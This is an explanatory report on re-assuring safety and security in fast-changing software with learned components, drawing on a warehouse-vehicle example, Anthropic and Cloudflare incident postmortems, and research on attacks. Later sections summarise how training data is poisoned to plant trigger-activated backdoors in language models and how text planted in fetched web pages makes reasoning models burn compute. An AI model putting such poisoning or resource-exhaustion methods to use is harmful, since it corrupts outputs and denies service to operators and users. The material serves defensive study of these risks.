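# Keeping safety and security assurance current in large, frequently updated software systems with AI components

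## Assurance and why frequent change undermines it

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property, usually safety or security. Engineers establish it by reviewing designs, running tests, analysing code and sometimes constructing mathematical proofs. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) defines it as confidence that software will work as intended, and do so securely under attack. An earlier National Academies report calls assurance "a human judgment of fitness for use", and that judgment takes time.

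A product released every two years can wait three months for an assessment. Much large software now changes weekly or faster, and some of it contains parts that nobody wrote by hand, such as trained models. Re-assurance, which means restoring confidence after a system or its surroundings have changed, then becomes continuous work.

### A vehicle that brakes for people

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse. A camera faces forward, an image model detects whether a person is in the picture, and a controller brakes if there is one. The controller is ordinary code. The image model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. The term also covers the features (the inputs prepared for the model), prompts and settings that the model runs with.

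Before the vehicle enters service, its makers write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to evidence and states its assumptions. If the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Here the claim is that the vehicle stops before it reaches a person standing in its path. The argument is a short calculation. The vehicle moves at 2 metres per second, and the model detects a person at 5 metres or more. The vehicle travels 1 metre in the half second between the image and the braking. The brakes then slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it travels another 2 metres before stopping (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It therefore stops within 3 metres, at least 2 metres short of the person.

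The evidence consists of detection tests on pictures from the warehouse, timing runs on the vehicle's own computer, and braking trials with a full load. The makers assume that the floor is dry, the lights work, the lens is clean, and nobody steps out from behind a rack at the last moment.

This argument depends on two properties, integrity and availability. Integrity means that the system's data, configuration and outputs are correct and that no accident or attacker has corrupted them. It fails if the model reports an empty aisle while a worker is standing in it. Availability means that users get the service when they need it and within the required time. It fails if the model correctly detects the worker but takes three seconds to do so, during which the vehicle rolls 6 metres.

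### What counts as a change

The timing runs are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the version of the software and the computer they measured. Engineers apply them to a new version by reasoning about what changed. If the new version only alters the colour of a status light, for example, they conclude that the old timings still hold. This reasoning is often sound for conventional code, because a reviewer can read the difference between two versions and see what it affects.

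A system's surroundings also change, and no code review will catch that. The National Academies give the example of an encryption algorithm whose implementation is provably correct, until later research shows that an attacker can work out the secret key from how long the computation takes. The code has not changed, but the security claim no longer holds. The National Academies write that assurance "inherently reflects a moment in time". In the warehouse, a wet floor would have the same effect on the safety claim. If water halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2, which brings the total to 5 metres and leaves no margin.

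Existing rules make some allowance for change. A US defence system needs an authorization to operate before it can go fully into service, and its owners must repeat the certification periodically or after major modifications. This requires people to tell major modifications from minor ones, which is difficult with learned components. The National Academies explain that a deep neural network's behaviour depends on billions of parameters set by training, so an auditor cannot judge whether the model is safe by reading its code. A small disturbance to the input can also have a large effect on the output. Retraining can change every parameter without changing any code, and nobody can tell by inspection whether that is a major modification.

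The list of things that count as a change gets longer as well.

| What changes | How it might happen in the vehicle | Evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Engineers retrain the model on last month's pictures | All the detection tests |
| Training data | Someone deletes near-duplicate pictures, and most of the crouching workers go with them | Detection of crouching people, from the next retraining onwards |
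| Input features | A new camera driver delivers darker images | Detection tests that used the brighter ones |
| Prompts | In a model that takes written instructions, "report any person" becomes "report any worker" | Tests with visitors in view |
| Serving code (the software that feeds the model and returns its answers) | A team makes the model process images in groups to save computing power | Timing runs |
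| Hardware | The supplier substitutes another chip | Timing runs, and detection tests too if the chip rounds numbers differently |

Several of these changes may never appear in the vehicle's source code, and the people who make them may not work on the vehicle at all. The effect of changing the serving code is easy to underestimate. If grouping the images adds one second of delay, the vehicle travels 3 metres before it brakes instead of 1, and needs 5 metres in total to stop. It then stops right at the worker's feet, even though the model is as accurate as before.

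Most changes do much less damage than that. A sensible team wants to re-check only what a change has put in doubt, which it identifies through change-impact analysis.

### Ninety days against seven

Suppose a full assessment of the vehicle takes 90 days and its makers release new software every week. About 13 releases go out during one assessment. By the time the assessors sign, the version they examined has been out of service for nearly twelve weeks.

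Hiring more assessors doesn't fix this. Thirteen teams working in parallel could cover every release, but each verdict would still arrive 90 days after a release that ran for only seven days. To have a verdict before the next release, the makers would have to cut the assessment to a week or release less often.

The gap matters more when each release is riskier. If each release independently had a 5% chance of breaking the braking claim, the chance that at least one of 13 had broken it would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The 5% is invented, and a careful team may do far better, but a risk that looks tolerable for one release adds up quickly when nobody re-checks the claim between releases.

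Releasing once a quarter would let assessors finish before each release, but it would also delay repairs, including fixes for security holes that attackers already know about. Each release would also contain three months of changes for the assessors to untangle. Freezing software creates safety risks of its own, which is why research on this problem has mostly tried to speed up assurance instead.

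### The research problem since 2021

Even before the current wave of AI, *Assurance 2.0 (2020)*, a manifesto for reforming assurance cases, reported that people saw traditional assurance as an obstacle to innovation, often costly and slow. It listed machine learning and "ultra-rapid system development" among the new difficulties, and proposed continuous, incremental assurance built on stricter arguments.

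In November 2021 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made this problem a research goal in a national agenda for software engineering. Microsoft, Google, SpaceX, Boeing and the US defence research agency DARPA, among others, contributed to the agenda. Its first question, as listed in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *SEI Asserts Bold Vision for Engineering Future Software Systems* (2021), is how to develop, assure and deploy future systems rapidly. The SEI's *Strategies for Moving from Waterfall Acquisitions* (2021), a set of slides for the Federal Aviation Administration, states the goal as "efficient & bounded reassurance of continuously evolving systems".

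"Bounded" is the hardest requirement to meet. It most naturally means that the effort of re-checking should depend on the size of the change, not the size of the system. Re-checking the warehouse vehicle after adding a status light should take an hour, and even a new image model shouldn't force anyone to repeat the battery charger tests. The institute's research roadmap allows 10 to 15 years. It puts systems with AI components in a separate research area, though the vehicle plainly belongs in both areas.

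Generative AI then arrived faster than the agenda had allowed for. In June 2023 about 70 people from federal agencies, laboratories and companies met at the National Science Foundation to revisit it. *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering*, the workshop report from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, identifies three of the agenda's areas as directly relevant: AI-assisted development, the assurance of continuously evolving systems, and the engineering of AI-enabled systems. The workshop concluded, among other things, that AI tools can hide the trade-offs people are making between a system's capabilities and its safety or security. By then AI was both a component of systems and a tool for changing them.

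A year later, the Software Engineering Institute's *Large-Scale Assurance* (2024) described the same difficulty, warning that the cost and time of re-assurance "can skyrocket" when engineers can't reuse earlier results.

DARPA had asked the National Academies how to make large defence software easier to change and easier to trust. The resulting 2025 report describes an ideal in which software comes with an assurance case, developers update the evidence as the software changes, and tools review that evidence automatically and often. This would suit the warehouse vehicle well. For the parts most likely to change, the National Academies want evidence that machines can produce and check. They would keep hand-written arguments for the overall design, which rarely changes.

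Frequent change does not always undermine assurance. Good counterexamples come from formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that code meets an exact specification. In early 2024 Amazon Web Services deployed a formally verified engine for deciding who may access what, which customers' requests invoke more than a billion times a second. When its engineers want to optimise the code, they can prove that the new version still meets the specification, so the evidence arrives with the change. The team found that it could alter the engine faster than before. But proof takes a lot of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof at its first release, and the proofs have since grown past a million lines.

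A proof also needs an exact specification. The vehicle's brake controller is a good candidate for proof, but the image model is not, because nobody can write down precisely which arrangements of pixels show a person. The model's makers can rerun their detection tests automatically every night, but someone still has to judge whether the test pictures resemble the warehouse as it is now, which is slower.

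The National Academies chapter on AI describes the risks of learned components but does not recommend how to use them, partly because the technology was moving too fast for solid advice and partly because the committee expected its general advice to remain valid as the technology changed. This leaves the hardest part of the problem open. The committee also asked DARPA to sponsor research and prototypes of a process for creating and maintaining assurance cases, which shows that four years after the agenda, keeping a case current still had to be piloted.

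### How fast the code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of what has happened to the pace of change at one company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds those changes to the codebase.

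The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, increased 2.3 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If a firm like this kept releasing weekly, each release would contain at least twice as many changes for an assessor to look at.

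How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, is an increase of about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods give smaller estimates, one of which is not statistically significant. Assessors face the extra changes whatever caused them. More importantly, the company was close to an ideal site, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound. The effect was also small and statistically uncertain in code repositories from before 2022. Large systems with serious safety cases are often old, so they may be speeding up much less.

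By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the firm's pull requests, according to the firm's own labels. That share is unusually high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. AI use that leaves no trace is not counted, so the real share is probably higher.

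Human review at the company did not keep up with the volume of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Human review is often part of the evidence for assurance, and a safety case may assume that a second engineer reads every change. That assumption can become false without anyone changing the product or the safety case.

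The study doesn't show whether the software became less safe or stayed as safe as before. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. A merged pull request is also not the same as a release or a retrained model, and the study gives no figure for how often a learned component in service changes.

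## How learned components corrupt results without stopping the system

When a conventional program breaks, it often crashes, returns an error code, or produces something that the next program can't read. A learned component seldom does any of these. The warehouse vehicle's image model outputs "person" or "no person" for any picture, including a completely black one. If a new camera driver darkens the images and the model starts to miss workers in navy overalls at the far end of an aisle, the controller still gets a valid output on time, and no error appears in any log.

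In a silent integrity failure, a learned component's output stays well formed and nothing raises an error, but quality falls for only some inputs. The drop is hard to see in an average. If a model handles 99% of requests correctly and a fault halves the success rate on 0.8% of requests, the model then fails on about half of the affected requests. Overall success drops only from 99% to about 98.6%, and it takes a large test to distinguish a drop that small from chance.

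Ordinary software can fail silently too. A payroll program that uses last year's tax rate will still print payslips, but the amounts will be wrong. Someone can look up the correct rate and write a test for it. But the image model has no exact specification, so its makers can only test it by comparing its answers with a sample of pictures that people have labelled, and they will miss any fault that doesn't show in that sample.

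### Why a small change spreads

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the mechanism in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and called it entanglement. A model combines its input features to produce an output, so if the usual values of one feature change, the next round of training may alter how the model uses all the others. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extended it to learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of training data.

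A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Imagine that the vehicle estimates the weight of its load from the current in its lift motor and the pressure in its forks, both converted to kilograms. Training gives the two readings equal importance:

estimate = 0.5 × motor reading + 0.5 × pressure reading

If the pressure sensor reads 100 kg too low, the estimate is 50 kg too low, and the makers have tested the brakes with an error of that size. Then a supplier changes the motor, the current becomes noisier, and retraining shifts the balance:

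estimate = 0.1 × motor reading + 0.9 × pressure reading

The same sensor fault now causes a 90 kg error. Nobody changed the pressure sensor, and it still passes its own tests, but the brake tests no longer cover what happens when it fails.

The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because plenty of changes make no noticeable difference. Sculley and colleagues also wrote from engineering experience and gave no figures for how often entanglement does harm. In conventional code, engineers can often keep the old evidence for any module that a change cannot reach. The entanglement argument rules out this shortcut for a trained model, which has no internal boundaries between modules.

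Even correcting the input data can do damage. Suppose a distance sensor has always read 10% short, and a model that uses it has learned to compensate. When the supplier fixes the sensor, the model still compensates, so it estimates that a person 4.5 metres away is 5 metres away. On the wet floor described earlier, the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop, so it could hit that person. Sculley and colleagues similarly warn about "improvements" to input signals, which the team that owns the signal may make at any time without telling the team that owns the model.

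Inputs can also disappear. In another of their examples, a company moves to a new product numbering scheme but keeps both the old and new numbers as model features. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model still relies on them for some products, so its predictions for those products go wrong.

Hand-set thresholds cause a related problem. Suppose the vehicle brakes only when the model's confidence in "person" exceeds 0.8. A retrained model may distinguish people from pallets just as well but give lower scores overall. A worker who used to score 0.85 could then score 0.75, and the vehicle would not brake.

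The input to one model is often the output of another, and many products now run on a base model that a different company trains and replaces. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has vetted the new version. This works, but the frozen copy goes stale and somebody has to maintain several versions at once. A team that releases weekly must also postpone improvements, and possibly security fixes, until the vetting is done.

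They also recommend an easy check: compare how often a model predicts each answer with how often that answer is the correct one. If people normally appear in 3% of the warehouse pictures and the model's share of "person" answers falls to 1.5% after an update, something is probably wrong. Splitting the figures by aisle or by hour helps to identify the problem. However, a useless model that guesses "person" at random 3% of the time would pass this check.

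### Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got noticeably worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, through its own service and two cloud platforms, and intends the answers to be equally good on all of them.

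The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

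The 30% is higher than the 16% because it counts people over weeks, whereas the 16% counts requests in a single hour. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 40 has a better than one in four chance of at least one going to the wrong server, if each is routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore consistently had bad experiences while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

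A misconfiguration on 25 August caused the second bug, which occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. This bug was the easiest of the three to detect, since a simple check for unexpected characters could have caught some of the errors. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process.

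The third involved numerical precision. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks one. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that on Google's TPU chips the most probable token was sometimes missing from the options, even when the software was set to always pick it. They added a workaround. The underlying cause was that the model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, while the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits to save time.

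That could lose the best token. In a hypothetical case, the token's probability is 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step sets a cut-off at the unrounded value and the next step compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below its own cut-off.

In late August 2025 the engineers released a rewrite that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The software used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made that search return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on the debugging tools could change the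 outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

The engineers' reasoning at each step is hard to fault. They found a real cause, fixed it and removed a patch that seemed to have no further use. But the patch had a second function that nobody had written down. An assurance case might have stated the assumption that the search always finds the best token, and someone might then have tested that assumption before removing the patch.

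Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released new versions first to small "canary" groups of users. The evaluations missed the decline partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end well after a bad token in the middle. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the failures harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

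Anthropic doesn't explain why the canary groups in particular failed to reveal the bugs, but timing may be one reason. The misrouting started small and did most of its damage 24 days later, after a separate change. Testing the first change on a few users could not have revealed that the second would worsen the misrouting.

Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a minor loss of efficiency, and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. This continuous evaluation matters most for re-assurance because none of these bugs involved a change to the models' weights, so tests of the weights on a correctly configured server would have kept passing.

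This is the company's account of its own failure. It reports how many requests went to the wrong servers but not how much worse the answers were, so nobody outside the company can work out how much harm the bugs did.

### Prompts and defaults in Claude Code

Seven months later, a similar problem occurred in a higher layer of the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers a month or more of complaints about Claude Code and two related products. This time the infrastructure was not at fault, and customers who called the models directly through the API saw no decline.

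One of the three causes was a deliberate trade-off. At the "high" reasoning setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic made "medium" the default. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disagreed with this choice. Anthropic added notices that they could switch back, but most stayed on the default, and in April the company restored the higher setting. The change had improved availability but reduced integrity somewhat, and the tests measured both without showing how much of one users would give up for the other.

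Another cause was an ordinary programming bug. To save time and money, the tool was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it discarded reasoning at every later turn of that session. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and the company's own staff using the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

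The third cause shows how a new base model can do harm indirectly. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's own) that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the added line had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

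| What changed | What users saw | Days until Anthropic fixed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Request routing | Worse answers, repeatedly for the same people | 30 |
| TPU server configuration | Stray foreign characters, broken code | 8 |
| Token selection code | Erratic quality | About 10 for one model, 18 for another |
| Default reasoning effort | Less capable answers | 34 |
| Clearing of old reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition | 15 |
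| System prompt | Poorer code | 4 |

The system prompt fault lasted the shortest time, although it was also the easiest to reverse. In a product that releases weekly, most of these faults would have persisted through at least one more release, and each new release would have made the cause harder to isolate.

Anthropic has since promised to evaluate every change to the Claude Code system prompt on each model separately. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual release for any change that might lower quality, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public. The company credits users' reports with finding these problems. Makers of driverless vehicles can't wait for complaints to reveal faults, though a chatbot company just about can.

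### Poisoned training data

The failures described so far were accidental, but an attacker can cause the same kind of failure deliberately by planting material in the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. The most worrying form is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then do what the attacker wants. In the warehouse, an image model with a backdoor might detect everyone except people with a certain sticker on their jackets. Its detection test results would be the same as a clean model's unless a test picture happened to show the sticker.

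*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large language models too hard to poison because they train on so much text. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also ran some tests with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

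The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of some 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The attack worked almost equally well on the largest models, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

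In smaller experiments, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, where a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect.

These results show that clean data doesn't dilute poison in the way people had assumed, but not that anyone can corrupt a commercial model with 250 web pages. The backdoors were simple, and the models were small compared with the leading ones. Commercial models also go through further training after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that such behaviour does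 survive, which is a stronger claim than Souly and colleagues make. In their language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which sensitivity to poison depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed. Those experiments fixed the share of poisoned tokens, not the number of documents, so they don't directly contradict the 250-document result, but they are a reason not to assume that the same number applies in every setting.

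An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, argues that this has always been the harder part, and that knowing the number therefore helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers may have more ways to do this than earlier research considered. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines the many websites where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. It notes that earlier research had concentrated on small sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set.

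Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to corrupt a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this risk in detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data to keep them accurate as the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor's signals during the retraining period can train the detector to classify them as normal, so that it later misses the real attack.

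### Tampered model files and what a signature establishes

An attacker can also target the finished model. Many companies download a model that somebody else trained and adapt it to their own use. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor, or replace a good file with an altered one on its way to the user. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated backdoors that persist after the new owner fine-tunes the model or gives it additional safety training.

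The first defence is to confirm that the file is the right one by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes completely if a single parameter is altered. NIST recommends the same check for training data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. If the publisher also provides hashes, anyone who downloads the data can detect the substitution.

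A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a publisher. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record describes where the model came from, including its training data, the code and settings that produced it, and who ran the training.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the published fingerprint | Whether an attacker replaced the file and the fingerprint together |
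| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file | Whether a thief had the key |
| Signed provenance record | The signer vouches for this account of the model's origin | Whether the account is true, and whether the listed data contained poison |

None of these checks involves running the model. A signature is computed the same way for any file, whether or not the model inside works properly. If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. The provenance record is also valid, and may even list the source that contained the poisoned text.

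A signature on the weights also leaves out much of the learned component. All six of Anthropic's faults could have occurred with correctly signed weights, because they came from routing, server configuration, code, a default setting and a prompt. A signed record that also covered the prompt, settings, serving software and compiler version would at least show that something had changed and when, which would have been useful on 29 August.

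Such records are useful for re-assurance mainly because they show which parts of the system have changed. If the hashes show that the weights are identical to last month's, the makers can keep any evidence that depends only on the weights and concentrate on the parts that differ. Matching hashes don't show that the model is safe, because they will also match if last month's model was unsafe and hasn't changed.

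Checking the behaviour itself is much harder. Vassilev and colleagues list methods that filter suspicious training data, try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, or inspect the model's internal workings. Most came from research on image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern, and they work less well against subtler triggers. The taxonomy also reports a theoretical result that partly explains this difficulty. It shows that without extra assumptions about the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A model that has learned "sticker means no person" has learned a pattern in its training pictures, as it was supposed to. The resulting advice is to treat a model as an untrusted part and design the rest of the system to limit what a bad output can do.

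### Where integrity and availability attacks overlap

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to deny other people timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to make the system produce wrong output that serves the attacker's purposes. Other categories, which matter less here, cover stolen information and misuse. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes Anthropic's bugs, even though Anthropic's users suffered a loss of integrity in the sense used here.

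Poisoning can attack a model's availability or its integrity. In an availability attack, the poison degrades the model on all inputs until nobody can use it, and teams can usually detect this because the standard accuracy figures collapse. In an integrity attack, the poison affects only a few chosen inputs, or only those with a trigger, so the accuracy figures barely change. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. Teams can use this distinction to judge whether their ordinary tests could detect an attack.

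Real attacks don't always fit neatly into either availability or integrity. NIST files the attack on industrial detectors under availability, but the detector keeps running and gives a wrong answer that suits the attacker, which sounds much more like an integrity attack. The same goes for an early attack on spam filters, in which poisoned examples made the filter misclassify legitimate mail and block it, so users lost access to their messages. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, although the model still responds and produces gibberish only when the trigger is present.

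Accidental faults can also both corrupt a system's results and make it less available. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning made answers worse, and it probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have had cached. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, one fault caused some servers to return errors and others to give wrong bot scores.

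The kind of failure depends partly on the software that receives the output. If the vehicle's image model returned gibberish, a well-designed controller would detect it and brake, and the warehouse would lose the use of the vehicle for the afternoon. But a mistaken output of "no person" would not trigger the brakes.

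## How learned components interrupt service

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had its worst outage since 2019. The trigger was a faulty file listing the inputs for a machine learning model. The model gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and website owners can use the score to block bots. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

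The account that Cloudflare (2025) published the same evening is detailed enough to follow the fault from a database to the error pages (times are in UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers deployed a change to permissions on the database cluster that produces the file. It let users see details of some underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly.
2. The program that builds the file asked the database for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant. Until then it had always received one set of columns. Now it also received those of the underlying tables.
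3. Each extra row became a feature. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the bad version had more than 200.
4. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles every request, reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts at most 200. The bad file exceeded this limit.
5. The newest version of the proxy crashed, and from about 11:20 visitors to many websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features would have to more than triple to go from 60 to over 200, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference in its account.

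The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and a rebuild produced a bad file only if it ran on a part they had already updated. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This made the engineers suspect an attack, as did the failure of Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted outside Cloudflare's systems and went down at the same time by coincidence. The gradual update did not limit the damage, because every bad file went to the whole network within minutes.

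Engineers stopped the rebuilds and restored an older file. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### One bad file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and both versions received the bad file. In the new version, a check found too many features and returned an error. The code that called the check didn't handle the error, so the program stopped. The old version kept running but couldn't generate proper scores, and it gave every request a zero. Cloudflare published the faulty lines from the new version but not the corresponding code from the old one. The most likely explanation for the zeros is that the old code continued after the error with an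 empty or default value.

The same fault therefore caused an availability failure in the new proxy and an integrity failure in the old one. Websites on the old proxy that used the bot score to block bots wrongly blocked many real people, for whom this amounted to an outage. Websites that ignored the score were unaffected. A monitor that counted only error responses would have shown the old proxy as healthy throughout.

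The limit of 200 was a reasonable precaution because it capped memory use and left plenty of room, but the proxy responded poorly when a file exceeded it. If the proxy had rejected the bad file and kept the previous one, the model would have worked from a feature list a few minutes old, which is a mild fault. The engineers ended the outage three hours later by restoring an old file by hand.

Cloudflare has promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input. It also plans to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network, and to review how every part of the proxy handles errors.

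### Requests that use up the computing power

An attacker can interrupt a service by sending requests that need far more work than usual. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sponge Examples* that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same length. In a language model, for instance, unfamiliar spellings take up more tokens. One typing error increased the token count of a 16-letter word from four to seven.

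Inputs designed to exploit such differences often made language models take 30 times as long and use 30 times as much energy. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character text took 6 seconds instead of 1 millisecond. The effect on image models was weaker.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have made the problem worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request like this:

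cost = k × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here k is the cost of processing one token. The number of reasoning tokens depends on how hard the input seems to the model and can be much larger than the other two. Many users pay a flat subscription, so the supplier bears the extra cost.

The attacker doesn't need to be the user. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted text in material that an application might fetch, such as web pages and code repositories. The text made models do a lot of unnecessary reasoning, but they still answered the user's question. On one set of simple questions, OpenAI's o1 used about 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160, or 46 times as many. All its answers were still correct, so an accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

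The factor of 46 is so high partly because the questions were easy. On murder mysteries, o1 used 1,300 tokens without the attack and about 7,700 with it, or six times as many. Three coding agents passed all their unit tests under attack while using 1.1 to 12.7 times their usual reasoning tokens. Upgrading to a newer model didn't help. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with about 1,710 for Claude 3.7, from February 2025.

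A small number of such requests can bring down a small server. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent ten a minute to a small model running on four older graphics cards. Each request took about four minutes, so about 40 were in progress at once. If each had taken six seconds, an average of one would have been in progress. Each request in progress also uses memory, and after about 80 requests the cards ran out and many requests failed.

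Li and colleagues chose a limit of ten requests a minute because commercial services commonly allow that many. The limit gave no protection because it counts requests regardless of how much work each one causes. A large supplier has far more hardware than the test system, however, so an attacker would probably need many accounts to do comparable damage there.

Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of the traffic was hostile. The hostile traffic took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. Each hostile request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

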